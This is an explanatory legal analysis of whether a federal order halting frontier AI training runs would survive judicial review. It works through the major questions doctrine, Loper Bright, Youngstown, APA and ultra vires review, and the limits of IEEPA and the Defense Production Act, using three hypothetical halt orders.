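# Limits on an executive order halting AI training: the major questions doctrine, Loper Bright and Youngstown

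## The halt order and the questions a court would ask

A halt order is a binding federal order that requires AI developers to stop, or not to begin, specified training runs. No US President or agency had publicly issued one by early December 2026. If one did, a developer could sue, and a federal court would have to decide whether the executive branch had the power to give such an order. Much of the answer would come from recent law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in a majority opinion in 2022, courts will not read unclear statutory words to grant the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and to settle the meaning themselves. In a much older case, *Youngstown* (1952), the Court ruled that President Truman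 could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

### What a training run is

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output falls from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialized chips. A frontier training run is one meant to produce a model at or beyond the level of the best existing ones, so the frontier moves as models improve. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the think tank Center for American Progress, makes this point when it defines the term.

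Nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists, so regulators have tended to use the amount of training computation as a stand-in. The best-known threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Suppose a chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second and a real training run gets 40% of that. A cluster of 25,000 such chips then does 25,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second and reaches the threshold after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

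The figure comes from President Biden's AI order of October 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, but it did not require them to stop training at that threshold.

Stopping a training run differs from blocking a release. A developer in the middle of a run has no finished product to withhold from customers. It can save the half-trained model and resume training later, though the delay still costs it money. Nearly everything the federal government did about frontier models in 2026 concerned access and release, so those actions are imperfect precedents for a halt.

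### Statutes, executive orders and agency orders

An American President often can't get a new law passed when one is needed, whereas in many countries the government controls a majority in parliament and usually can. Presidents are therefore strongly tempted to act without a new law, and courts regularly have to decide whether existing law authorized the action.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes over the President's veto. It can bind private companies directly. It can also hand a decision to an official, which lawyers call delegation. For example, a statute can let a cabinet secretary set a safety standard for cars.

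An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws was not a law and could not displace any state law by itself. President Trump could only announce a policy and direct officials to pursue it, for instance by having the Attorney General set up a task force to sue states. Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

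An executive order can still bind a company if the President is using a power over companies that comes from a source other than the order itself.

An agency, such as the Department of Commerce, is a department or other body that acts under statutes and has only the powers Congress has given it. It may issue a rule, which applies to everyone in some class, or an order, which determines the legal position of a particular party. Even a one-page letter in which an agency tells one company to stop what it is doing can be an order.

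The President needs a source of power for the order because of how the Constitution divides authority. Article I gives Congress the power to make laws. Article II gives the President the executive power, a few specific powers such as command of the armed forces, and a duty to see that officials carry out the laws faithfully. An official who commands a private company therefore needs authority from a statute or from the Constitution itself. A President might be right that a training run is dangerous and still lack the authority to stop it.

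### Three sample orders

A court's view of a halt order depends a good deal on who signs it and what legal authority the signer cites, so it helps to apply the same tests to three examples.

- Order A: The President signs an executive order telling all AI developers to stop any training run above 10^26 operations, and to begin no new one, for 180 days. The order rests on the President's authority in general terms and cites no statute.
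- Order B: The President declares a national emergency and then orders the same halt, with the same threshold and the same 180 days. This time the order cites two statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President control transactions involving foreign interests in a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct industry for the national defense.
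- Order C: An agency official signs a letter to one company, telling it to stop one training run for 30 days. The letter cites an existing statute that the agency already administers. Other developers carry on as before.

Of these orders, Order C is the closest to something that has happened. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, though the controls targeted access to models that already existed.

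### Federal policy in late 2026

On paper, federal policy on frontier models is voluntary. The main document is an order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".

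Section 3(c) of the order bears most directly on a halt. It provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The activities it lists include release and "development", and training is surely part of development.

That sentence would give a developer limited protection because it governs only how to read section 3 of the June order. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority and disclaims any right that a private party could enforce against the government. Trump or a successor could also revoke the order with a signature. So the order gives nobody the power to halt training, but it would not stop a President who found that power elsewhere.

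Trump's order opens by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a particular statute as the source of his authority. It does cite a few statutes, but only for a definition and to identify crimes that prosecutors should prioritize. The opening wording is enough for instructing officials and inviting companies to cooperate. Order A would use much the same wording to command companies, which is much harder to justify.

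Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an analysis of the June order, draws the same line. It argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and it predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt that lacked "plausible statutory backing". That prediction depends largely on what counts as plausible, because government lawyers can usually find some statute to cite. The harder cases are those, like Order B, where the statute is real but its fit is doubtful.

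The second voluntary document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed it, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but a court cannot enforce a moral commitment. The pact refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

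The companies later agreed to deadlines for the accord, the White House said on December 3, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of these steps would require a developer to stop training.

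In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than the documents suggest. The Center for American Progress describes a de facto licensing system for releasing frontier models "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". Its case rests on a sequence of events. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

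The think tank is a left-leaning critic of the administration, and it concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime. But the key facts don't depend on its politics. OpenAI confirmed the restriction, and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, independently described a rollout that was limited, under pressure from the administration, to entities the government had vetted. In remarks to Politico that PYMNTS carried, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval.

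Outsiders have little to check these accounts against. The administration finalized its voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. It had still not been released in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covers was unclear. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress paper, so the two pieces give only one author's view on whether "licensing" is the right word.

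Officials could also informally ask a developer to pause a training run, and a developer concerned about its government contracts and export licenses might agree. There would then be no binding order and probably no lawsuit. The question of legal authority becomes pressing when a developer refuses or when the government wants a halt that covers all developers.

### Whether any statute already authorizes a halt

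No federal statute in force in early December 2026 expressly authorizes an official to halt an AI training run. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, treats even a much milder measure, mandatory testing of some models before release, as a choice Congress had yet to make. It cites proposed legislation but no enacted requirement. The Center for American Progress urged Congress to consider giving the President a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to court review, and described two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

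IEEPA and the DPA do not mention frontier training runs because Congress wrote both long before anyone had carried one out. Their silence does not by itself settle whether they authorize a halt. Congress often writes broad statutes for one problem and officials later apply them to another, sometimes with the courts' approval. Most of the legal argument over Orders B and C would be about whether the statutes' general words cover a halt.

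### The questions in order

A developer might also claim that a halt restricted its speech, denied it due process or took its property without compensation. Such claims can succeed even where the government has a valid source of power. On the source itself, a court would work through five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Can the court review the order at all, given who signed it and what route to court the law provides?
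2. What do the words of the cited statute allow, on the court's own reading of them?
3. Is the question major, so that the government must show clear congressional authorization?
4. Could Congress delegate this power to the executive in the first place?
5. Does the President have power of his own, under the Constitution, to order the halt without Congress?

If the court can review the order, the government has two ways to win. The first is to show that a statute authorizes the halt and that Congress was free to delegate that power. If the question is major, the statute's authorization must be clear. The second, if the first fails, is to show that the President can order the halt without a statute.

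Order A rests almost entirely on the President's own power because it cites no other authority. Order B could face all five questions, and the President could fall back on the Constitution if neither statute supports it. Order C depends almost entirely on its statute, since an agency has no constitutional powers of its own. But its narrow scope helps, because a court may well find that pausing one run at one company for 30 days is not a major question, even if it would find that a 180-day halt across the industry is one.

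## How the order reaches a court: agency action and presidential action

How a developer can challenge a halt order in court depends on who signed it. A general statute lets companies challenge most agency orders, but it doesn't cover the President. A challenge to an order the President signed therefore has to rest on older and less settled law.

### Agency orders

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) is the general statute for challenging agency action. It lets a person harmed by an action sue once it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the result directly affects the parties. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to decide the relevant questions of law, and the Supreme Court relied on that wording in *Loper Bright*. The reviewing court must also set aside action that breaks the law, exceeds the agency's statutory authority or is arbitrary, for example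 because the agency gave no adequate reasons.

Order C fits this route easily because the agency has made a final decision and the company must stop training. The company can argue that the statute gives the agency no power over training runs or that, even if it does, the agency had no good reason to use that power on this run. The second argument could succeed if the agency's letter merely asserted a danger.

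### Orders the President signs

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts challenged the Commerce Secretary's method of counting overseas military personnel in the census, which had cost the state a House seat. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary's report was not final, because the President could still revise it, and that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. But the Court said that courts may still review the President's actions for constitutionality.

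Kovacs's *Constraining the Statutory President* points out that a President who uses a statutory power escapes duties that bind agencies, such as giving public notice and explaining the decision. Courts don't apply the APA's test for arbitrary action to the President either. A developer could not use the APA to make the President explain why the threshold in Orders A and B is 10^26 operations, or why the halt lasts 180 days. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* suggests that this freedom may be one reason President Trump has done so much in his own name.

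The Court narrowed the room for constitutional claims against a President in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). The first President Bush had approved a list of military bases to close, including the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The challengers said that the officials who drew up the list had violated the procedures in the base-closing statute. The appeals court treated this as a constitutional claim, reasoning that a President who exceeds his statutory authority violates the separation of powers. The Supreme Court held that exceeding statutory authority does not in itself violate the Constitution, since otherwise almost any statutory claim against a President would also be a constitutional one. It added that courts don't review how a President uses discretion that Congress has given him, and the base-closing statute put no limit on his discretion to approve the list.

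The Court distinguished *Youngstown*, where it had stopped a President on constitutional grounds, because Truman's lawyers had claimed no statutory authority for taking the steel mills. Order A would put a President in the same position. A developer challenging Order B would argue that the President exceeded his authority under IEEPA and the DPA, which is a statutory claim under *Dalton*. An order citing a doubtful statute may therefore be harder to challenge than an order citing none.

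How much harder is in dispute. *Unlawful but Unreviewable* (Jacobi and Monast, 2025) describes three decisions that year by panels of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many suits against the government. The panels rejected claims that the executive had taken power belonging to Congress, because each claim amounted to an allegation that officials had exceeded a statute. Jacobi and Monast, who work for an environmental law center, think the panels misread *Dalton*, in which the Supreme Court held that exceeding a statute is not always unconstitutional, as holding that it never is. The facts of *Dalton* support this criticism, since the statute in that case left the President's choice entirely open, while IEEPA and the DPA both contain limits.

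The full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear two of the three cases but has not settled the point. In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), six of ten judges found that the Environmental Protection Agency had likely violated a statute by canceling grants over a policy disagreement. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* (2026) identifies this as an APA claim. The court's short judgment did not mention *Dalton*, and the judges split evenly on the remaining grounds. In the other case, over the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the full court sent the dispute back to the trial court in June but kept the appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026).

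A developer might have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters and could sue. Florence Pan, one of the dissenting judges in Washington, wrote that the panels had departed from the Ninth Circuit's reading of *Dalton*.

### Ultra vires claims

A developer with no APA or constitutional claim can still ask for ultra vires review, a court's narrow power to stop an official who acts wholly outside the law when no statute provides for review. Courts used this power long before the APA existed.

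In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court explained how narrow ultra vires review is. The commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state and a local landowner objected, but the review statute allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to sue, and neither was a party. They argued that they could sue anyway because the commission had no power to grant such a license.

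The Court rejected the argument. It held that ultra vires review is available only when an agency has acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it and has done something a statute specifically forbids. Such review is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has barred all other forms of review. Quoting a lower court, the Court called an ultra vires claim a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. It concluded that Texas and the landowner were making an ordinary argument about statutory authority under the ultra vires label, and that they had another way to get review.

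The need for a specific prohibition would be a problem for a developer facing Order B, because no statute specifically forbids the President to halt a training run. Section 3(c) of the June 2026 executive order covers a similar subject, but an executive order isn't a statute. The developer would have to rely on the limits written into IEEPA and the DPA, and the government would reply that this is the same ordinary argument in another form.

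It isn't clear that the strict test applies to Presidents. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that the ruling could make presidential actions harder to challenge too. Lawfare argues that it changed little, because courts have long been more willing to review presidential action this way than agency action. That seems the better reading, because the Court was worried about people getting around the limits in review statutes, and usually no such statute covers the President's own acts.

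Later decisions mostly fit that view, although they don't settle it. In June 2026 the Tenth Circuit sent a challenge to two national monuments in Utah back to the trial court, which had refused to hear it. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that the trial court must now consider whether the President exceeded his authority under the Antiquities Act, though the appeals court did not hold that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an ultra vires claim. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by a lawyer who is suing the government on this theory, counts 176 cases raising ultra vires claims by the end of July. Challengers have won several, including one over a $100,000 visa fee.

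### Suing the official who carries out the order

Challengers usually avoid these difficulties by suing someone other than the President. An executive order needs officials to carry it out, and Wise notes in *Presidential Directives* that challengers often target the agency's implementation. The steel companies similarly sued the Secretary of Commerce in 1952. Such an official works for an agency, so the APA may apply to what the official does. The court also avoids giving orders to the President personally, which the Supreme Court has strongly indicated courts may not do.

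A recent example is *Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services v. Mullin* (2026). President Trump had issued a proclamation suspending entry at the southern border and denying asylum to people who crossed anyway. The Department of Homeland Security carried it out through three emails, a memorandum and training materials. The trial court struck down that guidance and barred officials from carrying out the proclamation in the same way. The D.C. Circuit agreed in April that the immigration statutes did not give the President the removal power he claimed. In June the government filed a *Petition for Rehearing en Banc* (2026), asking the full court to rehear the case.

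Orders A and B would probably name a department to monitor compliance, and developers could challenge the department's first letter or rule under the APA. The department would then need to show a legal basis for its own action, and the President's order would not be enough if the President lacked the power to issue it.

### The export control exemption

Order C becomes much harder to challenge if it cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that Act exempts the functions officials exercise under it from most of the APA, including section 706. The 1979 export control statute had a similar exemption. The usual justification is that export controls serve foreign policy and national security, and that officials may have to act quickly, on secret information, against a particular foreign buyer. Public comment and ordinary litigation would interfere with such action.

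The exemption matters because this Act is the most likely basis for the June 2026 order to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department already uses the Act to send companies private letters requiring a license for particular exports.

A company that received such a letter about a training run could still bring a constitutional or ultra vires claim. But according to Lawfare, where Congress has exempted an agency's action from the APA, courts generally step in only for a "blatant" error. The agency could misread its statute in an ordinary way and still win. The company might answer that the exemption doesn't apply because stopping a training run inside the United States isn't an export control function. A court could accept that, or it could decide that the company was only repeating its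 argument about what the statute covers.

### Emergency declarations

Order B begins with a declared emergency. A developer might want to argue that no emergency exists, but courts seldom consider that argument. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs these declarations, does not define an emergency, so judges have little basis for evaluating one. IEEPA does require an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with a substantial foreign source, but judges tend to defer to the President on foreign threats. Congress also has its own remedy, a joint resolution ending the emergency, although the President can veto it.

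Courts are much more willing to decide what powers a declaration gives the President. When businesses and states challenged tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the Court of International Trade ruled in May 2025 that the statute did not confer such unbounded authority. Lawfare notes that the government did not dispute that court's power to review the President's action on appeal. In the border case, too, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether a power to suspend entry included a power to remove people by new procedures. A developer facing Order B would be wise to make the same kind of argument.

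The government has been seeking broader immunity. The Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a polluter if he determines that the necessary technology is unavailable and that an exemption serves national security. Trump has exempted more than 180 facilities, and according to Just Security, the Justice Department argues that courts can't question his determinations, however unreasonable.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected the government's similar argument that courts could not review the President's finding of "cause" to remove a Federal Reserve governor at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains that the Court agreed only the President could decide on removal, but noted that Congress had neither allowed removal at will nor explicitly ruled out review. That reasoning may help a developer contest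 other findings behind a halt. It is less likely to help against the emergency declaration itself, because "cause" is a limit that judges are used to applying.

### Challenges to a whole rule

If an agency carried out Order B by issuing a general rule, the government could also argue that the rule should survive because the statute covers at least some of what it regulates. *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned a federal rule that extended gun regulation to kits for making firearms at home. The Supreme Court treated the suit as a "facial" challenge, meaning an attack on the whole rule instead of on one use of it, and upheld the rule because the statute covered at least some kits.

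*Update on VanDerStok "Deference"*, by Yeatman and Yates, reports that government lawyers have since asked for the same test in at least two other cases, one brought by an environmental group and one by a drug company. Yeatman and Yates work for Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues agencies, and they argue that the test can't be reconciled with *Loper Bright*. In an earlier post on Notice & Comment, they called the test more favorable to the government than the deference *Loper Bright* ended.

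The *VanDerStock* decision may not reach as far as the government wants. Libertarian Guide's *VanDerStock is NetChoice Redux* quotes a passage showing that the Court took the "facial" label "as given" because the plaintiffs had not disputed it, so future plaintiffs can still do so.

Suppose a rule halted every training run above 10^26 operations, but IEEPA allowed the government to stop only one of them, such as a run that a foreign company was paying for. Under the government's test, the whole rule would survive a facial challenge. A developer with no such foreign connection should therefore challenge the rule as it applies to its own run.

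| | Main route to court | What the developer would argue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | Constitutional claim against the officials who enforce the order | The President has no power of his own to order the halt | The government may name a statute in court and argue that the claim is really statutory |
| Order B | APA claim against the agency that carries out the order, or an ultra vires claim over the President's own act | The halt goes beyond IEEPA and the DPA | *Dalton*, the strict ultra vires test if it applies, and the facial test if an agency issues a rule |
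| Order C, ordinary statute | APA claim against the agency | The statute does not cover training runs, or the agency had no adequate reason | None special to this route |
| Order C, export control statute | Constitutional or ultra vires claim | The agency's error is blatant, or the letter is not an export control at all | The exemption from the APA |

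## The words of the statutes a President would cite

Order B cites IEEPA and the DPA, and both contain verbs broad enough to cover stopping a training run. The government would have more trouble showing that the statutes let it apply those verbs to AI training. IEEPA covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and Congress wrote the DPA to supply the military and other defense programs.

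### IEEPA's nine verbs

Presidents use IEEPA more than any other emergency statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists it as the only or main authority for 65 of the 71 emergencies that Presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act. IEEPA's central provision, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), lets the President investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a long list of dealings in property, including its "use".

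Some of the verbs fit a halt better than others. Investigating a training run would only get the government information. The power to block lasts only while an investigation is pending, though such a temporary freeze resembles a 180-day halt. The President could use "nullify" and "void" to cancel a transaction, such as a developer's contract to rent chips, and "direct" and "compel" to make the developer save its half-trained model and shut the cluster down. But these verbs are hardly necessary for Order B, because "prevent" and "prohibit" are ordinary English for making somebody stop.

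The statutory text therefore supports Order B more strongly than it supported the tariffs that the Court struck down in *Learning Resources*, because no verb on the list covered taxation.

### Whether a foreigner has an interest in the training run

The President can prohibit the use only of "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The official summary of *Learning Resources* describes the nine verbs as ways to sanction foreign actors or to control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. An American company training a model on its own chips, in its own American data center, is not a foreign actor, and the training is not foreign commerce. The government would have to find a foreign interest, most likely in the company's investors or its chips.

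Large AI developers raise money around the world, so a foreign pension fund might hold 2% of a developer's shares. The fund would have an interest in the company, but not necessarily in the company's chips. In ordinary corporate law, owning shares in a company does not make the shareholder an owner of its equipment. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), when it held that Israel did not own the subsidiary of a company in which it held shares.

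Government lawyers would answer that IEEPA covers "any interest", and that courts have read those words broadly in sanctions cases. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity that the government suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity was an American corporation and legally owned the assets, but the court held that a foreigner who stood to benefit from the property could also have an interest in it.

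That case probably doesn't extend to the pension fund, because a charity holds money for the people it helps, whereas a developer doesn't hold its chips for a small shareholder. The Treasury's practice also weighs against extending it, since the Treasury automatically treats a company's property as belonging to people under sanctions only if they own at least half of the company.

The argument from foreign-made chips is weaker still. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, but once an American buyer has paid for a chip and taken delivery, the manufacturer normally keeps no property interest in it. IEEPA also lists "importation", so a President could more plausibly stop a shipment that a foreign seller still owned. That would slow future training runs but would not halt one already under way.

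Some runs would involve a real foreign interest. A foreign bank might have a lien on the chips, a foreign landlord might own the data center, or a foreign customer might be paying for the model. IEEPA could plausibly support a halt in those cases, especially where the customer is foreign. But Order B applies to every developer, whether or not it has foreign connections.

The more basic problem with both arguments is that almost every large American company has some foreign shareholders and some imported equipment. If either were enough, IEEPA would let a President control the everyday operations of most of American business, and the words about foreign interests would exclude almost nothing. Courts generally avoid readings that give a statute's limits no effect.

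History supports the narrower reading. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, citing the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Three days later Congress approved his action and amended the 1917 Act so that Presidents could use it in peacetime emergencies. When Congress replaced those peacetime powers with IEEPA in 1977, the Senate committee reported that the new statute left out the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. That would be nearly decisive for a judge who gives weight to committee reports, but many judges don't, and in *Learning Resources* only Justice Jackson wrote that she would consult the reports on IEEPA.

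### A threat from abroad

The threat behind the emergency must also have a substantial foreign source. The Supreme Court's paraphrase in *Learning Resources* is slightly stricter and requires a "primarily" foreign source. If the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control or help an American criminal build a weapon, the source could be domestic, such as a data center in Texas.

A President would do better to cite the risk that foreign spies might steal the finished model. The part of Biden's 2023 order that relied on IEEPA took a similar approach. It used an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, and it directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would also require those companies to report dealings with foreigners that could result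 in a capable model. This part of the order clearly involved a foreign threat and foreign customers, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it caused considerably less controversy than the part that relied on the DPA.

Order B would have neither advantage. Even if a court accepted that foreign spies were a threat, the President could use IEEPA only to deal with the threat he had declared. Stopping all training would prevent the theft of future models only because no one could build them. A developer would point out that the government could require better security instead, although a judge might defer to the President on that.

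### The TikTok rulings of 2020

The President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of informational materials such as films and publications.

Two trial judges applied these exemptions to TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump issued an order against the app under IEEPA, and the Commerce Department then banned American companies from distributing it, hosting it or providing it with several other services. In September Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the ban on new downloads hours before it was to take effect. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked the restrictions in *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by three people who made videos on the app. In December Nichols blocked the restrictions he had left in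 place in September.

The government argued that it was regulating business services, such as web hosting, not the videos. Neither judge accepted this argument. A ban on the services that kept TikTok running would stop Americans from using the app to exchange videos with people abroad, and so would at least indirectly regulate informational materials. Nichols found that the ban probably also violated the exemption for personal communications.

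Both judges ruled on requests for preliminary relief, so they decided only what the challengers would probably prove. No appeals court reached the merits, because President Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021 and the government dropped its appeals. The judges also did not have to apply the foreign-interest requirement to a difficult case, since ByteDance was plainly foreign.

A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a model's answers are informational materials, that it sells them to customers abroad, and that a halt on training indirectly blocks their export. This argument seems much weaker than TikTok's, because TikTok's users were already exchanging videos, while Order B would stop work on a model that has no users yet and would leave older models available. The Treasury's rules for several sanctions programs have also long limited the exemption to material that is complete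 when the transaction takes place. The exemption would matter more if the government tried to stop a developer from sending a finished model overseas, but the Institute for Law & AI considers the law uncertain even in that case.

### What the DPA lets a President allocate

Title I of the DPA gives the President two powers over industry. Under the priorities power, he can make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when the national defense requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

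The government could use the priorities power to stop a training run by placing an order for all the computing time on a developer's cluster, which the developer would have to fill first. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the government would have to pay 25,000 × $2 × 24 × 180 = $216 million to occupy each 25,000-chip cluster like the one described earlier for 180 days. It would also need a defense purpose for the computing. Order B offers no contract, so it would have to rest on the allocation power.

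To allocate something normally means to share it out, but Order B tells developers to leave their chips idle, or at least to use them for something other than a large training run. Government lawyers would argue that anyone who divides up a scarce resource must be able to give some users none. During the Korean War, officials used the DPA to limit how much steel, copper and aluminum civilian manufacturers could have. The Commerce Department's current regulations go further, describing a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop producing an item or stop using particular facilities.

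Those regulations are the government's best evidence that an allocation can take the form of a prohibition. But they provide for allocation orders only where supply is short or where relying on priority contracts would badly disrupt supply. No court has decided whether the regulations correctly state the statute's scope.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the government might try to use Title I on frontier models by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or by ordering other companies to put different work ahead of frontier development. Its survey calls such a use of the statute "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps in part because nobody was sure of its legitimate scope. Presidents have nearly always used Title I to increase production, as when the government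 used priority contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks, ventilators and vaccines made faster.

Under section 101(b) of the Act, the President may use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in a civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting civilian supply so badly that it causes appreciable hardship.

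Advanced chips might satisfy the first finding. The second is a poor fit for Order B, which doesn't rest on any claim that the military is short of chips. But the government may be able to avoid making either finding. They apply to a "material", and the government could say it was allocating data centers, which are facilities, or cloud computing, which is a service. It could add that anybody may still buy chips under Order B, so the order doesn't control their general distribution.

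A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control of a civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that it was essential. Order B's 180-day halt would fall within the one-year limit.

### Production or restriction

Critics of using the DPA on AI often object that the Act concerns production, not restriction. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, bases this objection on the Act's text and past use. The Act's declaration of policy refers to productive capacity and supply. Title I gives priority to defense orders, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand capacity, and Presidents have invoked the Act for things like minerals, a pipeline and medical equipment. Mehra argues that AI is not in short supply.

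Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion, although they want the government to be able to restrict dangerous AI. They read Title I as a way to secure resources for national security, not to restrict access to them. On what they call a generous reading, Title I might let the government require cloud companies to favor customers it has vetted, or to refuse the others. Such refusals would stop some training runs, but only those of developers who rent their computing power.

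The Institute for Law & AI calls the production objection "legally dubious", but it is discussing the reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 order, so its reply helps a President defending Order B less than it seems to. The 2023 order didn't say which part of the DPA it used, but the survey concludes that it relied mainly on section 705. That section lets the President obtain information needed to administer the Act or to study the industries that support national defense. A government has an obvious reason to ask what an industry can produce, even if it never restricts anything.

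The reporting requirements were nevertheless unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The 2023 order required information on a continuing basis, and the department said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024. Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged the order before Trump rescinded it. So no court has ruled on whether section 705 authorized even the reports, let alone whether Title I would authorize a halt.

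Every allocation under the Act restricts somebody, so "production, not restriction" is too broad a description of the whole Act. The Korean War limits on metals restricted many manufacturers, but they left more metal for weapons. Order B would idle chips without sending them to anyone else, so the government would have to argue that a restriction can promote the national defense without supplying it with anything.

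The Act's definition of national defense gives that argument some support, because it includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and covers computer systems as well as physical ones. A President could argue that stopping a model built to break into power grids protects critical infrastructure. The wording allows that reading, but a power to stop training is a large one to draw from a verb about distributing resources. An order that moved chips from a private training run to a military project would be much easier to defend.

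### Whether the DPA is still in force

The DPA was almost certainly in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the renewals have become short.

The Act lapsed in October 2025, after its term ended on September 30. A law passed that November extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The report's 2026 update says the annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. In early September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended the Act again and, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported, funds federal agencies through December 11. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the DPA, along with other programs, to that date. Trump invoked the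 Act in October to boost oil production, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Lawmakers were discussing one that would last into February or March, and it could extend the DPA again.

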